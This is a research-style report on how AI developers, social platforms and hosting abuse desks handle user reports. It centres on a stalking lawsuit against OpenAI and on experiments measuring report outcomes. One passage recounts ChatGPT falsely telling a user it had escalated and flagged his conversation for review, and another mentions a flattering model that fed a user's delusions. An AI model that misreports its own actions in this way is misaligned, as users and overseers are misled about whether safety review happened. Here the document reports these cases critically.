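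The timeline below follows Doe's *Complaint* (2026) and, for April 2026, also *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Everything in it except the court's order is her allegation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI's automated system flags the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and OpenAI closes it. He appeals. OpenAI refuses the appeal the same day and tells him it will consider no more. |
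| 29 August | OpenAI writes that it closed the account incorrectly, apologises and restores his access. |
| By 31 August | He complains to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team that his paid subscription is still missing, and includes a link to a ChatGPT report that has Doe's full name in the title. The team advises him on logging in. |
| 13 November | He emails OpenAI about a medical conspiracy and blind-copies Doe. She forwards his email to the same two addresses, names him as her stalker, describes the reports and asks for a permanent ban. |
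| 14 November | OpenAI's support address replies that her report is "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company is reviewing it. She hears nothing more. |
| 15 November to 6 January 2026 | He leaves her threatening voicemails, sends her and her family a coded message about her disappearance, and texts her to ask who is going to kill her. |
| Mid-January | Police arrest him. He faces four felony counts, for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. |
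| 8 April | A court orders his release because the state took too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Doe's lawyers contact OpenAI. |
| 9 April | Doe sues. |
| 13 April | A judge orders OpenAI to keep his accounts suspended. |

Doe has never had access to her former partner's ChatGPT account. In *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), she explains that she knows many of his chats because he sent them to her or copied her on emails to OpenAI that contained them. Some of her allegations are therefore much stronger than others. OpenAI can use its own files to confirm or dispute the messages it exchanged with her and with him, but her claims about the rest of his chats are mostly inference.

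On 25 September the man sent Doe a screenshot of his conversation list, which included "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Doe alleges that the employee who restored the account on 29 August had these conversations in front of him. But the screenshot is from four weeks later and doesn't show when either conversation began. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their babies. Several of the "scientific papers" on the list he sent OpenAI are about that theory, which supports the guess.

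The same theory could explain the August ban. A classifier for weapons of mass destruction might well flag pages about hundreds of millions of suffocations a night. If so, the employee who lifted the ban may have been right that the man was not building a weapon. The bomb threats that led to his arrest came months later, so they are weak evidence of what he was typing in August, though Doe argues that the arrest proved the flag correct. It would be more damaging for OpenAI if someone correctly found that the weapons flag was wrong but never checked what else the account was doing, because OpenAI's rules also prohibited harassment and scoring individuals by their personal traits.

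### Where the notice could have met the account's history

Doe's notice arrived eleven weeks after the ban. OpenAI had several opportunities to connect her notice with what it already knew, some of them before she wrote.

On 29 August, the reviewer could have left a note on the account. If the chats by then contained the assessments of Doe, the note could have recorded that the user was writing hostile reports about a named woman, and staff could have matched a later complaint from her to it. Two days later, the man sent staff a link to one of the reports, so they didn't need to open the chats to see it. He had also begged the team to phone him, insisted that lives were at stake, and claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers faster than he could read them. Staff treated his messages as a subscription problem. A support worker whose job is to restore subscriptions might reasonably not click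 on the link, so the failure may lie in the lack of any instruction to pass on messages like his.

OpenAI's easiest opportunity to find the man's account came on 13 November, when Doe forwarded an email he had sent to the same two OpenAI addresses earlier that day. Her subject line included his, and she gave his name and email address. Many victims don't know which address their stalker used to register, but OpenAI could have found the account by searching its own inbox.

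The reply on 14 November came from general support, not Trust and Safety, and its writer gave only a first name. Even so, a search for the man's email address should have brought up the ban, the refused appeal and the reversal. Those facts would have made her report a second, independent warning about the same account, though they would not have proved her story. It would then have made sense to read his recent chats, which intrudes somewhat on an innocent user's privacy but doesn't take away his access.

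An open report could also have changed how OpenAI treated what the man did next. According to Doe, he used ChatGPT on 31 December to convert a sentence into Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain text. The sentence stated that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. Although it might look like a line from a detective novel out of context, OpenAI should have had a person review it straight away, because a woman of that name had reported the account's owner for stalking. Doe does not mention sending OpenAI a second notice, so the company may not have known about the voicemails. Its only reply to her had not named anyone she could send them to.

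OpenAI had at least part of the system needed for this. Its report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's history of policy violations, sends warnings, and can lead to the loss of a service or the whole account. The company doesn't explain what happens to a violation that a reviewer later withdraws. If a reversal erases the entry, the support worker in November may have seen a clean record. There are good reasons to erase it, since a false alarm shouldn't count against someone forever. OpenAI could meet both concerns by keeping the entry visible to reviewers, marked as withdrawn and with the reason, but not counting it towards an automatic ban.

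Closing the account in November would have taken away the tool that, according to Doe, let the man produce long, official-looking attacks on her faster than she could answer them. It would not have prevented everything that followed, because he could have left a voicemail without a chatbot, opened another account or switched to a competitor.

### OpenAI's answer and the court's order

OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that it had suspended the relevant accounts and continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards real-world support. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), the company later said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why it restored the account in August or what it did with the notice in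 November.

The phrase "first informed" is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe received on 14 November, unless OpenAI meant that it was first informed of the man's release from custody. The two sides also disagree slightly about the date. Doe says that on 9 April OpenAI promised to suspend the account, after her lawyers had warned the company that they were going to court. She alleges that the account was active and unrestricted until her lawyers demanded action.

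By OpenAI's own date, 146 days passed between Doe's notice and the suspension, though she received an acknowledgement after one day. Her notice arguably never led to any action, because the suspension followed a message from her lawyers. Her former partner waited only hours for a decision on his appeal and received a more favourable one the next day.

Besides a suspension, Doe asked the court to make OpenAI tell her if the man tried to use ChatGPT again, warn the police and his other targets, and hand over his chats. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers copies of the chat logs by 17 April and to keep the accounts suspended until a 6 May hearing on whether to grant a longer injunction. Press reports of the hearing's outcome are hard to find. The April order was temporary and did not establish that OpenAI had been negligent.

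OpenAI objected at the April hearing that barring a person from using ChatGPT for any purpose could violate his right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy shares the concern, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and nobody spoke for him. But the post points out that the constitutional problem arises only when a court orders the ban. OpenAI was free to close the account on its own, so this objection can't explain why it left the account open in November.

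### Reports that the model itself was the problem

Some reports call for a change to the product because closing one person's account would not fix the problem. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received early reports of this kind in March 2025, in emails about ChatGPT's uncanny understanding.

How long OpenAI took to act on the emails depends on which change one counts. The quickest came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o on the 25th and began withdrawing it three days later. But the emails had arrived the month before, so that version can't have caused them, and withdrawing it returned users to an earlier version. In August, five months after the emails, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It retired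 the model in February 2026, eleven months after the emails. Doe lists these steps in her complaint to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger, and alleges that her former partner was still using GPT-4o at the time of her notice.

None of this establishes that the emails caused any of the changes. OpenAI also had its own research, press coverage and lawsuits to respond to, and it would probably have replaced an ageing model anyway. A plausible explanation for the contrast between three days and several months is that the April update changed ChatGPT for everybody at once, so complaints arrived together and the company had a recent version to go back to. Delusions that build up over weeks of conversation affect far fewer people, and at different times. If the tendency is already present in earlier versions, engineers have to train it out rather than go back to an earlier version.

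Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming uses. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked the chatbot to report its own behaviour. It falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review and had flagged it repeatedly. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, obtained the full transcript and published an analysis of it in October 2025. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT has no way to file such a report.

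Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team himself, and received several automated messages before he reached a person. He was unusually persistent, and another user might have believed the chatbot's assurances and waited for a call from a safety team that had never received a report. Such a report does not lower a company's action rate or lengthen its time to action, because the company has no record of it. Adler recommended that developers make chatbots answer honestly about what they can do and give support teams enough resources to help people in Brooks's position. Developers could also enable chatbots to send a conversation to a reviewer when a user asks, which ChatGPT falsely said it could do.

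### How much the record reveals about action

A prompt reply is a poor guide to whether a company will act. Doe received a sympathetic reply within a day but, by her account, no action followed. CCDH's researchers received almost no replies and cannot know what OpenAI did with their reports. Developers under pressure to improve their reply rates could easily do so with automatic messages, which would not make people in Doe's position any safer.

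No public data show how often any of the six companies whose channels the previous section compared acts on reports that accuse a particular user of threatening someone. Doe's 146 days is the time to action for only one report, and it comes from a biased sample, since people whose reports succeed have no reason to sue. If a developer received 5,000 credible stalking reports a year, 50 people would have a story like hers if it mishandled 1% of them, and 2,500 would if it mishandled half. An observer might see only one lawsuit in either case, because few victims have the evidence, money or strength to go to court.

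The case is better evidence of how reports are handled than of how often developers act on them. Doe supplied a name and the right email address, the account had already been through a ban and an appeal, and the reported user had written to the same inbox that day. If her allegations are accurate, OpenAI mishandled a report that was about as easy to match to an account as such reports get. A victim who knows only that her stalker "uses some chatbot" would presumably have less success. The failure may have been one employee's mistake on a busy day, which OpenAI could show by explaining what happened to the notice.

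All of these cases involve OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that it handles reports worse than its competitors. ChatGPT has more users than most chatbots, and so more victims, more complaints and more attention from campaigners and lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic at least publish European figures on notices for parts of their products. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish separate figures on reports about Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI or Grok, and nobody seems to have run a test like CCDH's on any of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether these four companies do better or worse than OpenAI.

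ChatGPT's new status under the Digital Services Act brings yearly independent audits, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and these may soon produce better evidence. An auditor with access to the company's systems could follow a sample of reports from receipt to the account involved and then to a decision, which neither Doe nor CCDH could do. However, the audits will cover OpenAI's duties in the EU, so they may not cover notices like Doe's, which she sent from San Francisco.

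## What happened to user reports on social media platforms?

Social media platforms have handled user reports for much longer than AI developers have, and outsiders can check some of the results. A researcher who reports a public post can look the next day to see whether it is still there. Researchers, campaigners and former employees have used such checks and internal data to study how often platforms act on reports. The AI companies' figures don't show how often they act on the reports they receive.

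### Fifty fake nude images on X

People who find an intimate image of themselves on X can report it under X's rule against non-consensual nudity. If they took the picture, they can also report it as copyright infringement, because the photographer normally owns the copyright. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the choice of report makes a difference.

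The researchers used AI to generate nude images of five women who do not exist, and ran facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. Posing as the women in the images, they reported the 25 posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the 25 from the other five as non-consensual nudity. In every report, they said that the woman did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately.

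X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts. It removed none of the images in the nudity group during the three weeks that the researchers watched. X had promised in its policy to immediately and permanently suspend people who post such images, but it did not penalize or message the five accounts in that group.

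X may have made far fewer than 50 separate decisions. It took down the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so someone probably handled her reports as a batch. But even if X made only five decisions in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. If five of the ten decisions were removals, a random split would put all five in the same group only about once in 126 tries.

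The two groups of reports differed in more than their legal basis. In a trial run, X answered a short copyright message by asking for more information, so the researchers wrote a longer one. People who report copyright infringement must link to the original picture, which lets a moderator compare the two images in seconds. Consent is harder to judge because X allows consensual nudity and a picture rarely shows whether the person in it agreed to its publication. X also requires official identification for nudity reports, which an invented woman can't have. These differences might explain why X was slower or more sceptical, but they explain its silence less well, since it could have asked for more information, as it did in the trial run.

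The law better explains the difference. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, platforms that don't promptly remove infringing material after a valid notice can become liable for the infringement. At the time of the test, no federal law required platforms to remove non-consensual nude images, and Section 230 protected them from liability for most of what their users posted. X could therefore lose money by ignoring a copyright notice but risked little by ignoring a nudity report. The copyright law sets no fixed deadline, so X probably acted quickly mainly because of the threat of liability.

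The Take It Down Act now covers non-consensual nude images, so repeating the nudity half of the test would help to separate the effect of the law from that of the form. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, Hindi (2026) reports that Li expects legal pressure to work but warns of "collateral damage" from fast mandatory removals.

The test gives some grounds for that worry. X acted on all 25 copyright reports, even though the women who filed them did not exist and the researchers had generated their street addresses at random. Someone might use a similar false claim to silence another user. Legal pressure to act on reports can make a platform careless about checking whether they are true.

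### Warnings from Myanmar

Civil society groups in Myanmar got Facebook's attention through personal contacts. In September 2017, as hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims fled a military campaign, two chain messages spread on Facebook Messenger. One warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September, and the other warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhist nationalists the same day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg*.

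The groups found the messages and emailed Facebook on 9 September, three days after people began forwarding them. In an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) wrote that the warning reached him more than four days after the messages began circulating. By then, the messages had reached thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. The groups linked them to at least three violent incidents. According to WIRED, these included an attempt to burn down an Islamic school and the ransacking of Muslims' shops and houses.

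Zuckerberg later cited the episode in an interview as a success for Facebook's detection systems. The groups replied that they had detected the messages themselves. Facebook apologised that Zuckerberg had not been clearer about who first reported the messages, and said it had taken the reports very seriously. Seven months after the episode, the groups were still waiting to hear what Facebook had found and what it had changed.

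Most of the four days passed before the groups contacted Facebook. Messenger had no reporting function in Myanmar, so recipients couldn't report the messages, even though many didn't know the sender. The groups knew of no Burmese-speaking employee they could alert, and relied on a confident English speaker with connections at the company. A faster response to their email might have saved a day or two. A report button could have saved up to three more days, but only if Facebook also had someone who understood Burmese to read the reports.

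Having contacts did not guarantee action either. In December 2017, a list of Rohingya community leaders and activists "to be assassinated" spread among users even though the groups had flagged it, according to BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg Sent An Apology Letter About Myanmar*. Facebook later acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent its platform from contributing to the violence, and committed to better moderation.

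For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar spent a year collecting 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international human rights law to allow or require restrictions. The group waited a month, during which 132 of the posts disappeared, and then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook removed three, rejected 89 reports and never decided on the remaining eight. After the group appealed against the rejections, Facebook removed or restricted about 13 more posts.

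The posts were hard cases, which may help explain the low action rate of 3%. Facebook's software and other users had a month to deal with them first. The researchers also left out the most dangerous posts, which they reported immediately. Most of the posts in the sample mocked or accused an ethnic or religious group without calling for violence, and Facebook may not have agreed that they broke its rules.

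That disagreement can't explain the successful appeals. Facebook itself later judged that about 16 of the 100 posts deserved action, but its first review had caught only three of them. The timing of the rejections is also suspicious, because Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission but accepted reports at varying times. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may automatically reject reports that reach a deadline, though it acknowledges that batch processing could produce the same pattern. If Facebook does reject reports automatically, the median response time of four days mostly measures how long it leaves a report waiting before rejecting it.

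### The reports that users never send

Most users are less determined to report what they find than the researchers who ran these tests. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he gave a US Senate subcommittee figures that he had emailed to Zuckerberg and other executives two years earlier. In Instagram's surveys, 51% of users said they had had a negative experience in the past week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 had a negative experience, 51 reported it and about one got the content removed.

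Those figures cover users of all ages. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, Instagram's researchers initially found that 21.8% had been bullied in the past week and 24.4% had received unwanted advances. They later revised the figure for unwanted sexual advances to 13%. The 13% came from Meta's "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback" (BEEF) survey, according to The Record, a news site. Bejar's testimony doesn't include a separate reporting rate for teenagers, who may report more or less often than adults.

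Some users don't report what happened to them because no option on the form describes it. In September 2023, Bejar and the teenagers he knew could find no way for a minor to tell Instagram that a conversation contained unwanted sexual advances. He said platforms often force people to misdescribe what happened so that it matches one of the categories in the rules.

The 2% success rate is harder to interpret, because Facebook could have reviewed every report carefully and still removed very little. Bejar recalled that during his first period at the company, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to staff. For example, a photo of a party might upset a classmate who wasn't there but look harmless to anyone else.

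Bejar's team concluded that these teenagers needed help more than having content removed. It wrote a series of questions about what had happened, how the teenager felt and how strongly, and used the answers to suggest what to do next. Only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed an early version, which covered bullying and harassment. A later version had more steps and covered more problems, but 82% completed it. The team found that the best way to measure success was to ask users whether they had got the help they needed. By the time Bejar returned in 2019, teenagers no longer had access to these tools.

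In response to his testimony, Meta said it had worked with parents and experts to introduce more than 30 tools to support teenagers, according to Michigan Public (2023). The number of tools gives little indication of how many teenagers get help after a report. The European Commission has since preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content do not comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*.

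### What platforms publish under the Digital Services Act

Large platforms must publish figures on notices in the EU every six months. Since July 2025 they have had to use a standard template, and the first reports in that format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms must also send the Commission a record of each decision to restrict a user's content, for a public database. The number of actions that followed notices should be the same in both sources.

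In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the platforms' transparency reports for the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that followed notices of illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

| Platform | Average monthly users in the EU | Actions in the platform's own report | Actions in the Commission's database |
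|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 262 million | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| Instagram | 289 million | 89,275 | 81,599 |
| LinkedIn | 55 million | 484 | 24,570 |
| Pinterest | 85 million | 1,362 | 335 |
| Snapchat | 97 million | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| TikTok | 178 million | 95,993 | 59,412 |
| X | 65 million | 388,095 | None |
| YouTube | 479 million | 418,761 | 210,933 |

Only Facebook's and Instagram's figures in the database roughly match those in their own reports. Snapchat's total in the database is almost 600 times the one in its own report, so its action rate would depend almost entirely on which total was used. X reported 388,095 actions in response to notices but recorded none of them that way in the database. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or systems within each company produce the two sets of figures.

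Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists notices, actions and response times together for the first half of 2025. One notice can lead to several actions, so the fourth column only approximates the action rate.

| Google service | Notices | Actions | Actions per 100 notices | Median time to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 935,387 | 934,193 | 99.9 | Under 1 day |
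| YouTube | 741,820 | 424,148 | 57 | Under 1 day |
| Shopping | 907 | 462 | 51 | 1 day |
| Play | 2,263 | 857 | 38 | 2 days |

Google Maps' nearly perfect score doesn't mean it handles reports best. More than 99% of its notices alleged defamation, and many presumably came from businesses that wanted a bad review removed. Google processed about two-thirds of the Maps notices without human involvement. The score is probably high because removing a review is cheaper for Google than investigating whether it is true, though nearly all of the reviews may have been unlawful.

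Copyright accounted for 57% of YouTube's notices, while hate and harassment made up only about 1%. Google doesn't divide its actions by type of complaint, so a harassment victim can't tell from the table how YouTube would treat her report. Google could have rejected all 8,319 hate and harassment notices without much effect on the overall figure.

The figures also leave out many ordinary user reports. Unlike OpenAI, Google counts an action as its "own initiative" even if it follows a user's complaint that a post breaks Google's rules, as long as the user didn't submit a formal legal notice. Facebook reported about 172 million own-initiative actions in the second half of 2025, more than a thousand times as many as it took after Article 16 notices. If Facebook counts as Google does, some of those actions began with a user pressing a report button, and the comparison understates how much Facebook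 relies on reports from the public. Facebook also reported that its automated moderation in the EU had a recall of 52%, meaning that it catches only about half of the content it is supposed to catch.

### Poor reports, narrow rules or neglect

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports and correctly acts on 20. Its published action rate would be 2% whether 25 of the reports described real violations or 500 did, but it would have acted on 80% of the real violations in the first case and only 4% in the second.

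Some reports fail because the reporter makes a mistake. In late 2025, the European Commission had 41 organisations with expertise in hate speech test how quickly platforms reviewed their notices. They submitted 3,356 notices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published X's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that the five platforms that received the notices reviewed most of them within 24 hours. But every platform except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classified them as errors, and many of the errors seem to have arisen because the organisations used the wrong reporting channel. If specialists choose the wrong channel, a frightened victim could easily do the same. A platform that receives many misdirected reports should first check whether its own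 forms are causing the mistakes.

Other reports accurately describe something that the platform allows, like most of those that Bejar's team saw. Companies also change how strictly they moderate. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would aim for "more speech and fewer mistakes". Facebook's removals for hateful conduct then fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million a year later, according to Human Rights Myanmar. Facebook may now leave up a post that it would have removed in 2024, even if a reviewer reads the report carefully.

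Neglect is hard to prove from outside, but there are signs of it, such as X's silence about the nudity reports and Facebook's rejections at identical intervals and reversals on appeal. Someone with access to the platform's files could get better evidence by rereading 100 randomly chosen rejected reports. If the posts broke the platform's rules and the reports made that clear, the platform neglected the reports. If the posts were harmful but allowed, the rules are too narrow. If the rereader can't tell what the reporters were complaining about, the platform needs a better form or should ask reporters more questions.

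### From public posts to private chats

AI developers have similar incentives to ignore reports. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to act on Jane Doe's notice about her stalker, just as X had none to remove the fake nude images. X's failure to enforce its nudity policy suggests that victims shouldn't rely on a developer's terms of use, even if those terms clearly prohibit harassment. A smaller share of victims probably report abuse to chatbot developers than to Instagram, because many people who receive a threatening email will never learn that a chatbot wrote it.

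Finding the reported material is much harder for a chatbot company than for a social media platform. Li's team gave X a link to each image, and the researchers in Myanmar could press a button beside the post, but the woman with the forty emails has no link to give. Even if the developer finds her former partner's account, it still has to connect the emails to that account, perhaps by searching his stored conversations for an unusual sentence from one of them. If he edited the drafts heavily or wrote them with another company's chatbot, the search would find nothing even though her complaint about him was true.

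Her report may also be the only one the developer receives. Hundreds of people can see a public post, so a platform that overlooks one report may get another within the hour. Even the private messages in Myanmar had thousands of recipients, any of whom could have reported them if Messenger had provided a way to do it. A conversation with a chatbot usually has one human participant, and in her case he is the person she wants to report. A developer therefore can't wait for several complaints about the same account, though that would be a reasonable way to prioritise reports about posts.

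The remedies also differ, because removing an image from X limits how many more people see it, while deleting a chat does not recall an email that has already been sent. To prevent further harm, the developer usually has to restrict or close the account, which harms an innocent user much more than losing a single post. But the developer can read the man's instructions, whereas X's moderators had only a picture to judge from.

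Outsiders can't see whether a private chat has been removed, but they could test a developer by posing as both the abusive user and the person who reports him. A researcher could open an account as an invented stalker, use it to draft harassing emails to a colleague who has agreed to receive them, and have the colleague report the stalker. The researcher could then log in each day to see whether and when the developer closed the account. Half of the reports could include the account's email address and half only a name, to show how much the address matters. Some of the reports should be false, as they should be in a larger version of CCDH's test. The researchers would also need a plan in case the developer reports the invented stalker to the police.

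## Do the sender and the wording of a report change the response?

Internet companies handled abuse complaints before social media existed. A company that hosts websites or sells internet access usually has an abuse desk, a team that handles reports of malware (harmful software), spam and attacks coming from its customers' sites or machines. An average-sized provider can easily receive thousands of reports a day, according to *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017). The desk can pass a report to the customer, clean or suspend the site itself, or do nothing.

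Companies mostly act on these reports voluntarily. Malware on a hacked website typically harms visitors rather than the company hosting the site, so the host has little incentive to pay for its removal. AI developers are in a similar position when someone uses a chatbot to harass someone else. But an infected website is public, so researchers can randomly assign different reports to similar sites and see which sites get cleaned.

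### Detailed and minimal reports

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, took sites that the public had reported to StopBadware, an anti-malware non-profit, over two months in autumn 2011 and randomly divided them into three groups. For the first group, they emailed the hosting companies and site owners a detailed notice with evidence of how the site was spreading malware. They sent a minimal notice for the second group and nothing for the third. If criminals had registered the web address themselves, the notice went to the company that had sold it to them.

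Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without a notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. The gap hardly changed after the first day, so most recipients who acted because of the evidence did so right away. Minimal notices worked about as well as sending nothing. A second notice from another source did not help either.

One likely reason is that hacked sites often look normal. An employee who is told only that a site is infected may visit it, see nothing wrong and close the report. If the report explains where the malware is and what triggers it, the employee can reproduce the problem.

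### The same report from three senders

Industry guidelines advise abuse desks to consider a sender's reputation when deciding which reports to believe. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reputation matters, using notices about 240 websites infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked machines. The researchers randomly assigned each site one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware. All the notices had the same detailed text, except for a link to clean-up advice on the sender's own website. The researchers sent no notices about another 246 infected sites, which served as a control group.

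Asprox changed its behaviour partway through, so the researchers analysed two campaigns separately. The table shows the results after 16 days. The median times cover only sites that became clean.

| Sender | First campaign: sites | Clean | Median time | Second campaign: sites | Clean | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 17 | 35% | 14 days | 229 | 26% | 8 days |
| Individual | 23 | 70% | 4 days | 57 | 49% | 2.5 days |
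| University | 17 | 65% | 4 days | 61 | 44% | 3 days |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 2 days | 62 | 48% | 1.5 days |

Sending a notice had a statistically significant benefit. In both campaigns, differences as large as those between the four groups would occur by chance alone less than once in 500 tries. The differences between the three senders were not significant in either campaign.

The experiment rules out a very large effect of the sender's name, at least when the notice is detailed, but not a smaller one. The researchers had planned for 80 sites per sender, but splitting the experiment left far fewer in each campaign. StopBadware did best in the first campaign, but each sender had only about 20 sites. In the second, its clean-up rate was almost identical to the individual's, but with groups of about 60, its true advantage could still have been as large as 17 percentage points. The experiment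 also leaves open whether a well-known sender would make a vague notice more effective.

The experiment also did not retest the value of detail, because every notice was detailed. Its results support Vasek and Moore's finding that a detailed notice is better than none, but the finding that a minimal notice is no better than none comes from the earlier experiment.

Notices led to fewer clean-ups in the second campaign, which Çetin and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of verifying the infections. Asprox had become harder to detect, and many infected sites showed an error message unless the visitor arrived through a particular link from a phishing email. Clean-up rates also varied far more between individual hosts than between senders. The American host InMotion cleaned all 14 of its infected sites in the sample, while the French host OVH cleaned about a fifth of its 38.

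Of the 480 contacts the researchers wrote to, 89 replied, and only 11 of those replies clearly came from a person. Sites whose contacts replied personally were the most likely to be cleaned, but 48% of the sites whose contacts never answered were also clean after 16 days. Some of these would have been cleaned without a notice. Even so, silence is weak evidence that a company ignored a report, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the single reply that the Center for Countering Digital Hate received from OpenAI.

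### Warnings to tens of thousands of website owners

Researchers have also warned people about security flaws that attackers might not have exploited yet. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested such warnings on 44,790 vulnerable websites. They randomly divided the sites into five equal groups and left one without a warning. They used a different channel for each of the other four: standard addresses such as "webmaster@", the contact in the domain registration records, the hosting company, or outside coordinators such as national computer emergency response teams (CERTs).

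The researchers sent 35,832 reports, and recipients opened only 2,064 of them, or 5.8%. In the two groups where the researchers wrote directly to the sites, they could confirm reaching a contact for only 1,150 of 17,916 sites. Emails for 5,232 sites bounced, and for more than half of the sites the researchers could not tell what had happened to the emails. When someone opened a report, the chance that the flaw was later fixed was about 40%.

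A report adds most when the recipient would not otherwise have found the problem, so the overall effect depended on the type of flaw. Most of the sites had known flaws in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and a free update was available. After a month, the flaw was gone from 25.8% of the warned sites and 23.3% of the unwarned ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Many owners had updated WordPress anyway. The other 925 sites had flaws of their own that the owners probably didn't know about. Owners fixed the flaw on 12.6% of the warned sites in this group and 2.2% of the rest. A single repair to a shared piece of code accounts for nine of the 93 fixes, but the gain was still much larger than for WordPress.

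Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, ran a similar experiment, warning thousands of network operators about problems such as industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied the recipient and the amount of detail. Detailed messages sent directly to the operator's listed abuse contact worked best, raising the share of contacts who fixed anything by about 11 percentage points. Most contacts still did nothing, and many who acted fixed only some of their machines. Brief messages also created extra work, since 15 of the 23 recipients who wrote back for more information had received a short message without a link to further details, while three had received the detailed version.

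The two teams' evidence conflicts on whether including full details helps. After their main experiment, Stock and colleagues emailed full technical details to control-group sites that were still vulnerable. The WordPress sites among them had a lower fix rate than sites whose owners had received a short email with a link to the details. The researchers suspect that the longer emails triggered spam filters or made recipients suspicious. A company that collects reports through its own web form doesn't have this problem, so the results favouring detail are a better guide for AI developers.

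Reminders had little effect. Stock's team sent them after two and four weeks. More people opened the reports after each one, but the number of fixes rose only slightly, and most of the campaign's effect on WordPress sites came in the first week. Li's team wrote again to a random half of the contacts who had done nothing after a month, and that half fixed no more than the other half. Both teams repeated information they had already sent, so their results don't show what happens when a victim writes again because the threats have got worse.

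*Didn't You Hear Me?*, a 2018 follow-up by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, tested six kinds of email on about 20,600 sites, with 3,934 others as a control group. One kind carried a digital signature to prove who sent it, another came from a sender called "Vulnerability Notification", and another was a friendly note that left out the technical details and asked for the right person to contact. The researchers again sent two reminders. They identified spam filters and distrust of the sender as obstacles, but also found that some owners hesitated to fix flaws they knew about. Telephone calls, letters and social media messages did not look more promising than email.

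AI developers should do better than these website owners at receiving reports, because they invite reports and employ people to read them. But a report can still reach the wrong person inside a company, as may have happened with Jane Doe's notice to OpenAI about her stalker.

### Trusted flaggers

The abuse desks in Çetin's experiment had no working relationship with the senders, but some providers prioritise reports from organisations they know, much as online platforms do with trusted flaggers. The Dutch internet provider KPN calls these organisations "trusted complainers". Some providers trust certain reporters enough to take down a site automatically.

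Personal relationships seem to help. Jhaveri and colleagues describe one team that used its contacts at hosting companies to get 16 of 20 spam-related hosts cleaned up. Another team wrote to the providers of 19 servers spreading malware, and only seven responded. The two teams dealt with different companies and kinds of crime, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Access to a trusted group can get a report to someone who reads it, which is a different benefit from having a respected name in the sender field. In Stock's 2016 experiment, outside coordinators opened 70 reports about previously unknown flaws, and Ops-T, a closed community of vetted security professionals, accounted for 36 of them. Of the 20 national CERTs, 18 responded to the researchers' email, but ten of those 18 did not open any reports.

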